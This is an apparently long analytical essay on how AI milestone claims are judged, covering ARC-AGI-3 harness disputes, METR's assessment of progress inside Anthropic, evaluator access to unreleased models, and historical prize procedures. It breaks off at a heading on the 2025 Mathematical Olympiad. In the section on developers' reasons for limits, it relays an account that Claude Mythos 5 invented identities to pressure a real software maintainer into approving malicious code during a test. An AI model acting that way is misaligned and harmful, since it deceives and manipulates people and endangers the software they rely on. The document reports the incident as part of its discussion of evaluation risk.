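When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, it refused to use any special harness for official scores. Every model got the same short instruction to play the game and win, and could carry its written replies from one turn to the next. Of the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at only 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%.

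An experiment supported the foundation's refusal. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on yet another. Much of the improvement evidently depended on whether the researchers' strategies suited the game, so it was weak evidence of how well the model itself could adapt.

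In July 2026 the foundation verified a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had helped solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI investigated the result and published its explanation on July 29. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. When the game record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

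OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier part of a long conversation. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex.

Some readers compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that the foundation had just verified for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison is unreliable because OpenAI used the public games and the foundation used the semi-private ones. But Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings fair if any customer could use them, but still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. He saw "a potential parity issue" when developers use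 different settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as the foundation reported the settings and the cost.

By the time Astra launched, the foundation had two official test conditions. The Standard harness keeps only a model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's tools to preserve hidden reasoning and compact long conversations. The foundation published Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% together, each labeled, and promised to report both conditions in future.

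OpenAI reported the 99.9% score in its launch post and said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. Its scorecard listed this score next to Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had earned that score with the Standard harness. In a note on the scorecard, OpenAI estimated that Sol would have scored "in the ballpark of ~30%" under the newer conditions.

| What is compared | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
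|---|---|---|---|
| Both with the Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 points |
| Both with OpenAI's settings | About 30% (OpenAI's estimate) | 99.9% | About 70 points |
| Sol with the Standard harness, Astra with OpenAI's settings | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 points |

Astra is much better than Sol in every row, so OpenAI could have shown large progress without comparing scores from different harnesses. The Next Web (2026) reported the 99.9% and 7.8% together without mentioning the harnesses, then corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *Results*, on the foundation's own website, also lists Sol's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in one column without indicating that they came from different harnesses.

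Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI also changed other figures in its launch post after publication. The Next Web lists five changes. For example, Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. In the draft that OpenAI gave reporters before the launch, the ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6%, the result at maximum reasoning effort. The published post used the slightly better result at high effort. Readers could trace both ARC figures to their source because the foundation had published scores for each effort level, but they had no comparable outside record for the hallucination rate.

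### Which harness is the right test?

The Standard harness is the better choice for comparing models because every developer gets the same conditions, and nobody benefits from having better engineers build the surrounding software. A model must also decide what is worth writing down, which is a useful part of learning. The foundation can read those notes but not the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it knows less about how a model reached its answer when the model uses the adapter.

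A strict rule also protects the benchmark from harnesses that do much of the problem-solving. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Claude models reached 99% on the public games with their harness. The harness has a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. It ran one Claude model first, reran any game that scored below 80 with a second, and kept the better result. This was an engineering achievement, but the score doesn't measure how either model would do alone on an unfamiliar game.

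Fairness to the model is a good argument for using the Provider Adapter. The foundation wants people and AI systems to take the test under the same conditions, and its human participants remembered what they were thinking one move earlier. A person who lost that memory after every move would probably play badly too. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its customers get this feature, so a test without it measures a version of Astra that few people would use.

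The objection to tailor-made harnesses also applies much less to the Provider Adapter. Its settings are general, and Astra scored 99.9% on games that OpenAI's engineers should not have seen. OpenAI studied its model's failures on ARC-AGI-3 before recommending the settings, but it was already using those settings in other products.

One of the foundation's results complicates OpenAI's explanation. Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", even though that run should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the adapter manages the record of the game rather than from the model's access to its earlier reasoning.

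The Provider Adapter condition seems more relevant to a ruling on AGI, because ARC Prize's definition refers to a system, and a system can include memory software. A judge who relied on the 99.9% score would have to name the system as Astra with OpenAI's adapter, and the ruling would not cover Astra without the adapter. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing how well different companies' models learn.

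### The results of December 2026

The choice of harness can change which company is ahead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation released its results for the year on December 4, including these scores for newer models. The Provider Adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the foundation's results list, which doesn't name the harness, but the score can't be the Standard one.

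| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI leads by about two points with the Provider Adapter, while Anthropic leads by about 11 with the Standard harness. A contract that rewarded "the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore have two plausible winners. The Standard scores still distinguish the best models, but the Provider Adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they hardly do.

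The annual competition, which requires entrants to publish their solutions and run them offline, also produced large gains. Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24% the year before. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from hidden tasks. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

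A system can score well on ARC without being broadly useful, and the reverse is also true. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A small puzzle-solving model like this can't write software or hold a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and its rivals could do both, yet they had scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March.

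### Why the foundation certifies scores but not AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this when Astra came close to one, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation had, however, been willing to say that AGI had not been reached. When it published its human data, before Astra, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and presented the dataset as proof.

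The two positions are consistent if passing the benchmark is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. The foundation's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, so a system that can't learn simple games that ordinary people can learn doesn't meet it. The games don't test many other skills, such as running a shop, caring for a patient or speaking a new language, and a system that learns the games may still fail at those. The foundation acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

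The foundation can also certify a score with its own resources, since it owns the tasks, controls the test conditions and can publish recordings of the games. To rule on AGI, it would need evidence about skills it has never tested, and a wrong ruling could damage the trust that makes its scores useful.

The foundation also has interests of its own. It exists to measure the gap between AI and people, and it raises money to build new tests of that gap. If it declared that AGI had arrived, donors might see less need for another benchmark. Lab sponsors, though, might prefer a positive ruling, at least for their own models. These interests don't mean the foundation is wrong about Astra, but they are reasons not to make it the sole judge.

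A more serious problem is that a series of necessary conditions never has to end. The technical report calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", and the foundation can always publish a harder test. Chollet proposed a stopping point in December 2024. He said AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That is a real standard, but it would take repeated failures by test designers to show that no such tasks remain.

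ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, may move away from that standard. It will test whether AI can create new ideas, according to Faisal, and many people would also find that hard. A low score would be good evidence that an AI system isn't AGI under the foundation's definition if ordinary people find the tasks easy. If most people also fail them, it would show only that the system can't match unusually inventive people.

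The parties to a contract don't have to wait for the foundation to settle this. They could tie a payment to a verified score, specifying the benchmark version, harness, reasoning effort and maximum cost, and ARC Prize could certify the result without mentioning AGI. But the parties would have to choose the threshold carefully. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months, so a payment tied to a score that looked remote when the contract was signed in March could have come due in September.

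## Getting access to unreleased models

The ARC Prize Foundation normally tests models that the public can use. But developers have their strongest models before the public does, and sometimes never release them, so an outside judge may be evaluating an older, weaker model. Five days after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a stronger model internally.

### The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof

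OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) credits its proof to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The public had no access to this model, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports. OpenAI had been training it since August 28, and its agents found the proof on September 5 after about 88 hours of work. OpenAI was therefore already running a better model than Astra when Greg Brockman told reporters on September 3 that people might date AGI to "this model", meaning Astra.

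A claim that OpenAI had AGI that week could have referred to any of several systems. Astra was the one customers could buy, and its part in the proof was converting the finished argument into a form that a computer could check, which took 17 hours. The internal model was stronger, but OpenAI was still training it and switched its agents to a newer version partway through. The system that found the proof was bigger than either model, with roughly 10,000 agents working at once, tools for running code and a stored copy of the internet.

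OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising, and used the coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A judge applying the charter's phrase "highly autonomous" would have to decide how much that help mattered.

The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with the internal model's proof. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and judge the internal model by Astra's failures, which are weak evidence of what the internal model could do. A judge's finding that Astra was AGI would have settled whether OpenAI had AGI, but a finding that it wasn't would have left the question open, because the internal model might still have qualified.

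To repeat the test, a judge would also need a computing budget as well as permission. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) while solving Navier–Stokes. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $1.3 million, or 130 times the ARC Prize Foundation's nominal limit for one run.

### Degrees of access

| Access | What a judge can establish | What stays open |
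|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product does on the judge's own tests | Whether the developer has a better model, and whether refusals hide some abilities |
| Early interface | The same for a model not yet on sale | Whether the developer will change the model before release |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working | Signs that it remembered an answer or recognized the test | Whether the text reflects how the model really reached its answer |
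| Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | What the model can do after further training or without its refusals | What the developer's other models can do |
| Internal usage data | How much of the developer's work AI does, and how fast its models improve | Whether AI caused the improvement |
| Staff interviews | What the internal figures mean and what still slows the work | Whether staff judge their own speed correctly |

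One good demonstration through an ordinary interface can show that a model has an ability, but ruling an ability out takes deeper access, because a model may fail at a task it is capable of. It may refuse a dangerous request, or do badly with an unsuitable harness. A judge who has the weights can train the model further to see whether the ability appears.

Outsiders can learn something even from published figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note that July, METR (2026) calculated the effect on a researcher's total output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. One of the economic models it used, the Cobb-Douglas model, multiplies coding and other work together, each raised to the power of its share of the researcher's time. If coding used to take half of that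 time, eight times as much code makes total output 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as large. Total output more than doubled in every model that METR tried.

The factor depends heavily on the assumption about code. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the factor falls to 2. Better models also depend on more than researchers' output. By Cotra's square-root rule, a factor of 2.8 would make algorithms improve only about 1.7 times as fast, which is too little to double overall progress. METR's calculation counts only AI's help with coding, so the true figure could be higher. Someone with only public information could tell that AI was helping, but not whether Anthropic's progress had doubled.

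Internal information can be weak evidence too. METR found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty people generally have in estimating such things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should survey or interview employees and managers instead.

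### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR conducted interviews at Anthropic between August and October 2026 as part of the most detailed outside study so far of progress inside an AI developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as "employee-like access". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyze data.

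METR's own list of what it received, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes:

- metrics from the main stages of training
- the computing power used for training in each domain
- benchmark scores for internal models
- Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts of how a future model would score

Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also didn't try the unreleased models itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the lack of unrestricted access to them as a limitation, but Brinsa reports that METR never asked to use them. METR wanted to know how fast the models were improving, and existing scores were better evidence of that than a few weeks of new tests would have been. A judge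 deciding whether one of those models was AGI would have needed to use it.

### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the ECI index. An index of this kind gives each model an ability, *A*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. In its simplest form, the formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*D* − *A*))

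A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73%. But moving from four units above the difficulty to five raises the score only from 98% to 99%, so a benchmark is a poor measure of further progress once a model has nearly mastered it. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly close to this point.

The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate, in Anthropic's system card for its Haiku model, was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9. To place these models on a timeline, METR could use the day each became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

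The choice of comparison made a bigger difference. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times, or about 17 months of progress at the earlier rate in a year. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

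METR therefore relied on judgment as well as calculation to conclude that progress was about twice as fast. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The explanations given in interviews were less consistent. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff saw "signs of life".

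The estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. A news summary by AP (2026) left this out and reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR considers the link between its figure and broader abilities uncertain.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold details that could speed up other developers.

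METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is better than silent editing because readers at least know where the gaps are. For its updated review of the February report, however, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

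Readers can see the range of estimates, compare the alternative assumptions and criticize the choice of October 2025 as the dividing line. But most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, so nobody outside the company can recalculate a model's score from the raw results.

Outside readers can check much less of the claim that AI caused most of the speedup because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. They have only the figure of roughly 80%, METR's statement that it is very uncertain, and METR's reputation to go on. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have settled on a different number. The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, but the public version gives little independent support for any precise estimate of AI's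 share of the speedup.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

### What government evaluators receive

Governments began testing unreleased models by agreement with the developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after their public release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar voluntary arrangements. The US announcement set no minimum testing period and gave the institute no power to delay a release. It also tied access to models intended for public release, so it is unclear whether the agreements covered models kept for internal use.

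The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024. They called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. The British institute later got deeper access. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the institute non-public details of its safeguards, the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and models without the usual refusals. The institute was mainly looking for ways around the safeguards, but testers can also see more of what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

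The length of access can matter as much as its depth. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had months. A computer can run many test tasks at once, but evaluators also need time to study the failures, fix their harness and try again. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled after OpenAI changed two settings. An evaluator with only a few days might have missed the problem and reported that the model was much weaker than it was.

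Government institutes have one advantage over METR: access to classified knowledge about subjects such as nuclear weapons. Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent evaluators. A pledge leaves the details to each company, whereas bills in Congress would place evaluators inside developers by law.

### EU and Californian law

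The EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the European market. It doesn't apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before that point. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption covers developers' pre-release testing. If they are right, OpenAI could have trained its internal model, run 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes and kept the result secret without any obligation to European regulators over the tests themselves.

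However, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so it may not apply to an agent working on live websites. The Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for "systemic risk", which they can know before training ends. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Once a model is covered, the Commission can demand access to it, including its source code, for an evaluation.

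A model that a company uses only for its own work is a harder case. The Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If a developer used an internal model to write most of the code for its next public model, the developer could call that an internal process, but a regulator could argue that it was essential to the product.

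California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

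These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and the law doesn't entitle the office to test a model. It also doesn't require anyone to assess whether a model is AGI. The state would probably have learned little under this law about whether OpenAI's internal model outperformed people at most work, because a model could do so without its developer judging that it posed a catastrophic risk.

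### Developers' reasons for limits, and the answers

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The security concern is reasonable, since a developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights. Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March. It also reported that attackers had probed its systems in May and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

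These incidents are a good reason to keep weights on the developer's own machines, but a weaker reason to refuse access altogether. Evaluators can work on those machines, and METR's study of Anthropic used records and interviews. Testing also carries risks other than theft. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account of a test by a British government institute in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Tight controls on what a model can reach during a test would address this danger, whether the developer or an outsider runs the test.

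The worry about speeding up rivals is harder to answer. A precise account of which research tasks AI speeds up most, and how, would be useful to every competitor, and if it sped them all up, the public would bear some of the risk. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which purpose each one served. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

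A confidential reader wouldn't satisfy everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of whether people could lose control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to "verify" a company's claims. Researchers have no settled methods for it, so they need to see and debate the evidence. This objection is stronger for a judgment such as METR's 80%, where experts could look at the same facts and disagree, than for a score on a fixed test, which a competent evaluator can confirm in private.

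METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the developer financially or operationally, but an evaluator that needs the developer's permission for its next study does depend on it in an important way. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing one company's cooperation wouldn't end its work, but only Anthropic could have shown it Anthropic's unreleased models. An evaluator would be freer to object if a contract guaranteed it access for several years, whatever it published about the redactions.

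## Procedures from earlier disputes over scientific and technical milestones

Like AI evaluators, judges of earlier scientific and technical claims have had to depend on the claimant for evidence. A laboratory that announces a new chemical element holds the only records of the few atoms it made, and in the 1760s the clockmaker John Harrison owned the only watch accurate enough to find a ship's position at sea. Outside judges assessed both claims, with very different results. Mathematicians, astronomers and geologists have also had to settle who decides whether a milestone has been reached, and in 2025 two AI developers tested the rules of a school competition.

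### New chemical elements

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Physicists make the heaviest elements by firing a beam of nuclei at a target, and weeks of work may produce only one or two atoms. These atoms soon decay, so physicists identify them from the decay chain, the series of lighter atoms that each one turns into.

In 1964 Georgy Flerov's group at Dubna, north of Moscow, announced element 104. American scientists were skeptical and in 1969 announced that they had made it by their own method, according to Science News. Discoverers normally name their elements, so each side used its own name. Physics Today's *IUPAC/IUPAP Committee Mediates Custody Battle Over Heavy Elements* (1993) describes years of conflicting claims by Dubna, Berkeley in California and a third laboratory, GSI in Germany.

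The international unions of chemistry and physics appointed a working group to judge claims to have discovered new elements, and it published its criteria in 1991. A laboratory must show "beyond reasonable doubt" that a nucleus with a new number of protons exists and lasts at least 10^-14 seconds. The group chose this cutoff because it is an estimate of how long a nucleus needs to acquire its outer electrons, which give an element its chemistry.

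Even this precise standard didn't end the dispute. The working group had written it after the experiments, and the three laboratories disagreed with the group's findings. In 1994 the chemistry union proposed a list of names, but the American Chemical Society rejected it in favor of its own (Deseret News, *Scientists name calling dispute finally solved*). The final list was a compromise. Element 105 became dubnium, partly because Berkeley had already received similar recognition more than once, according to *Names and symbols of transfermium elements* (1997). The union's council approved the list 33 years after Flerov's announcement, by 64 votes to 5 with 12 abstentions (IUPAC, 1997).

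Later claims went more smoothly. Between 1999 and 2016, joint working parties of independent experts ruled on elements 110 to 118 using the 1991 criteria. Each took between two and four years, and the laboratories accepted the decisions, according to Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues (2020), in *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)*. Their report updates the criteria and describes how future panels should work:

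- Each union chooses three of the six members, and nobody from a laboratory making a claim may serve.
- The laboratory must publish its evidence and state plainly that it is claiming a discovery. A paper that reports only a "candidate" doesn't count.
- The date of discovery is the day the laboratory submitted its paper, not the day it saw the atoms.
- The panel can demand the raw data.
- The panel weighs the criteria against each other and doesn't simply count how many the experiment met.
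- Two to four referees check the draft ruling, and anyone may comment on the published version for five months.

Several of these rules would suit AI claims. Greg Brockman's statement "for me personally, I do think we're there" would not have counted as a claim, so no panel would have had to interpret it. The rule on dates would settle whether a milestone is dated from the day an internal model reached it or the day its developer submitted the evidence.

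The unions would like another laboratory to repeat every experiment, preferably with a different technique. They can waive this if the data leave no reasonable doubt and a repeat would be an unreasonable burden. For example, the 1990s group credited a German team with element 109, although the team had at first observed only one event.

The retracted claim to have made element 118 shows why repeating experiments matters. In June 1999 a Berkeley team reported making three atoms of it in ten days of running its accelerator. Laboratories in Germany, Japan and France tried to repeat the result and found nothing. In 2001 the Berkeley team ran the experiment again, and one member, Victor Ninov, reported a new decay chain that his colleagues couldn't find in the data with their own software. They then checked the 1999 files and found that the original chains weren't there either. In July 2001 the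 team withdrew its claim (Berkeley Lab's *Results of Element 118 Experiment Retracted* (2001)).

An investigating committee later concluded that Ninov had fabricated the data, which he denied. The committee found it "incredible" that nobody else on the team had examined the original data in 1999, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab Concludes that Evidence of Element 118 Was a Fabrication* (2002). The other laboratories could check the claim because they had their own accelerators. Outsiders cannot rerun a developer's internal model, so a mistaken or invented result about it could go undetected for much longer.

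The unions' procedure failed in 2015, after a working party credited laboratories with discovering elements 113, 115, 117 and 118. The chemistry union announced the result on December 30, before its executive committee had approved it and without showing the findings to the physics union. Scientific American's *The Battle behind the Periodic Table's Latest Additions* reports that one official wanted to avoid press leaks and satisfy the laboratories, which were eager for the news. He gave his approval in less than an hour because he believed referees had already done their work.

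Most of those referees came from the laboratories that had made the discoveries. One of them, Vladimir Utyonkov of Dubna, thought that 15 independent experts were doing the scientific review and that he was only checking facts and figures. Physicists at Lund University in Sweden had warned the working party that the decay chains for elements 115 and 117 probably didn't match as claimed. At a meeting in May 2016, most of the researchers present voted to delay naming the elements, but the unions named them anyway.

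The unions then changed the procedure so that both presidents review a panel's findings before a joint announcement, and the unions run their own peer review alongside the journal's. Claes Fahlander, one of the Lund critics, helped write the updated criteria. Developers may be the best available experts on their own models, as the laboratories were on their elements, but they aren't independent. An AI evaluator that lets a developer check a draft for errors should therefore disclose that and find someone else to judge whether the conclusions follow.

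### The longitude prize

Sailors in the early eighteenth century could find their latitude from the sun or stars but had no reliable way to find their longitude. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000, then a fortune, for a method accurate to half a degree at the end of a voyage to the West Indies. It appointed a board of commissioners, including naval officers, politicians and astronomers, to judge the entries.

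A navigator who knows the time at home can find longitude by comparing it with local time, as shown by the sun. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so half a degree of longitude corresponds to two minutes of clock error. No clock in 1714 could keep time that well on a rolling ship. Many astronomers preferred the lunar-distance method, which uses the moon's position among the stars as a clock.

Harrison spent decades building sea clocks, and in 1761 his son William took the fourth, a large watch now called H4, to Jamaica. After 81 days it was about 5 seconds slow, once William had corrected for the rate at which it normally lost time. This error was 24 times smaller than the prize allowed. The board refused to pay, objecting that nobody had agreed on the rate beforehand, that Jamaica's longitude was uncertain, and that a single good voyage might have been luck.

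For a second trial in 1764, the Harrisons declared the rate in advance, and the board sent astronomers to Barbados to establish the island's longitude. H4 was wrong by about 39 seconds after 47 days, a third of the permitted error. One of the astronomers was Nevil Maskelyne, who was also there to test the lunar-distance method. In 1765 he became Astronomer Royal, which gave him a seat on the board.

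The board accepted that H4 had met the accuracy limit but persuaded Parliament to add conditions. Harrison would get half the money for explaining how the watch worked, and the rest only after showing that others could make watches like it. Maskelyne tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months and reported that it couldn't be trusted to keep longitude within one degree over a six-week voyage. The board then wanted Harrison to make two more watches himself, although another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, was already copying H4. Captain Cook later took Kendall's copy to the Pacific and praised it.

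Harrison appealed to King George III, who had Harrison's next watch tested at a private observatory. In 1773, eleven years after H4 reached Jamaica, Parliament awarded Harrison £8,750. He was 80, and the board never gave him the full prize.

The board was reasonably concerned that a navy needs many watches, and one that took a genius years to build was of limited use. The 1714 act had also required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea", which could be read as a demand for affordable copies. But the board explained what that phrase meant only after Harrison had met the accuracy limit, and by then each new condition looked like an excuse not to pay him.

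Most definitions of AGI leave similar gaps, so a judge could accept one impressive demonstration or require a hundred. Either standard might be fair if everyone knew it in advance. Maskelyne may have tested H4 honestly, but he had devoted much of his career to its main rival. A judge with such a conflict of interest should leave the testing to someone else, as the ARC Prize Foundation's staff must if they have a personal interest in a lab.

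### The Clay Millennium Prizes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. An official description defines each problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) then requires a solution to get through several stages:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes it, although the institute can relax this condition.
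2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
3. The institute decides that the solution has gained general acceptance among mathematicians. It may consider articles, conferences and other awards.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field.
5. The institute makes a final decision.

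The institute doesn't take applications or accept solutions sent to it directly, because it assumes a plausible solution will be "effectively unmissable". It gives no reasons for its decisions and normally keeps the records private for 50 years.

The institute has awarded one prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians wrote out the details, and the institute offered him the prize in 2010. He turned it down, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose ideas he had built on, deserved as much credit. Under the institute's current rules, an award can include someone who did earlier work.

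AI has now produced proofs for two more of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A computer has checked both proofs in a formal language, but under the older rules that does not bring a prize closer. Alpöge posted the Riemann proof on his own website as code, not in a research paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). If a suitable journal published it in June 2027, the institute could not award the prize before June 2029.

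The Clay Mathematics Institute is in no hurry to change its prize rules, which include a two-year wait. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expects an arduous effort to reach "rigorous human understanding". The institute acknowledges that its rules predate modern proof checking but defends them because they concern understanding as well as correctness. A checker can confirm in hours that a proof is valid but can't explain it to anyone, so the wait now has much less to do with finding mistakes.

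The official problem descriptions have become more useful as correctness has become easier to check. OpenAI could say exactly which part of the Navier–Stokes problem it had settled. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, it settled statements C and D of the description. Both statements let an outside force act on the fluid. Someone interested only in fluids with no outside force might call that a lesser result, but it has counted as a solution under the description since 2000.

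A computer-checked proof can also prove too little. MathWorld reports that a group of experts assessed one such proof submitted for the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics of particle physics. They found that it constructed a theory satisfying one standard set of axioms but left open whether the theory has a "mass gap", which the problem also requires. The software had confirmed what the proof established, but people still had to compare that with the official problem description. Similarly, when a benchmark score is offered as proof of AGI, people still have to judge whether the result counts as AGI.

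Credit is harder to settle than correctness. The Rundown AI describes a dispute over research credit and the handling of unpublished drafts around the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, but the institute could still award it because it doesn't take claims. The rules provide for giving a prize to "one person" or to several solvers and don't mention AI. The institute would have to decide whether the credit belongs to OpenAI's staff, to earlier mathematicians or to nobody.

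A two-year wait works for mathematics because a true theorem stays true and a late payment harms few people. The same wait would be far too slow for a capability threshold that triggers safeguards. It might suit a historical verdict on whether Astra was the first AGI, although few people would still be using the model by the time the verdict was due in September 2028. Parties to a contract would also want reasons for a decision, and a company that lost billions of dollars would be unlikely to accept one whose records stayed secret for 50 years.

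### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

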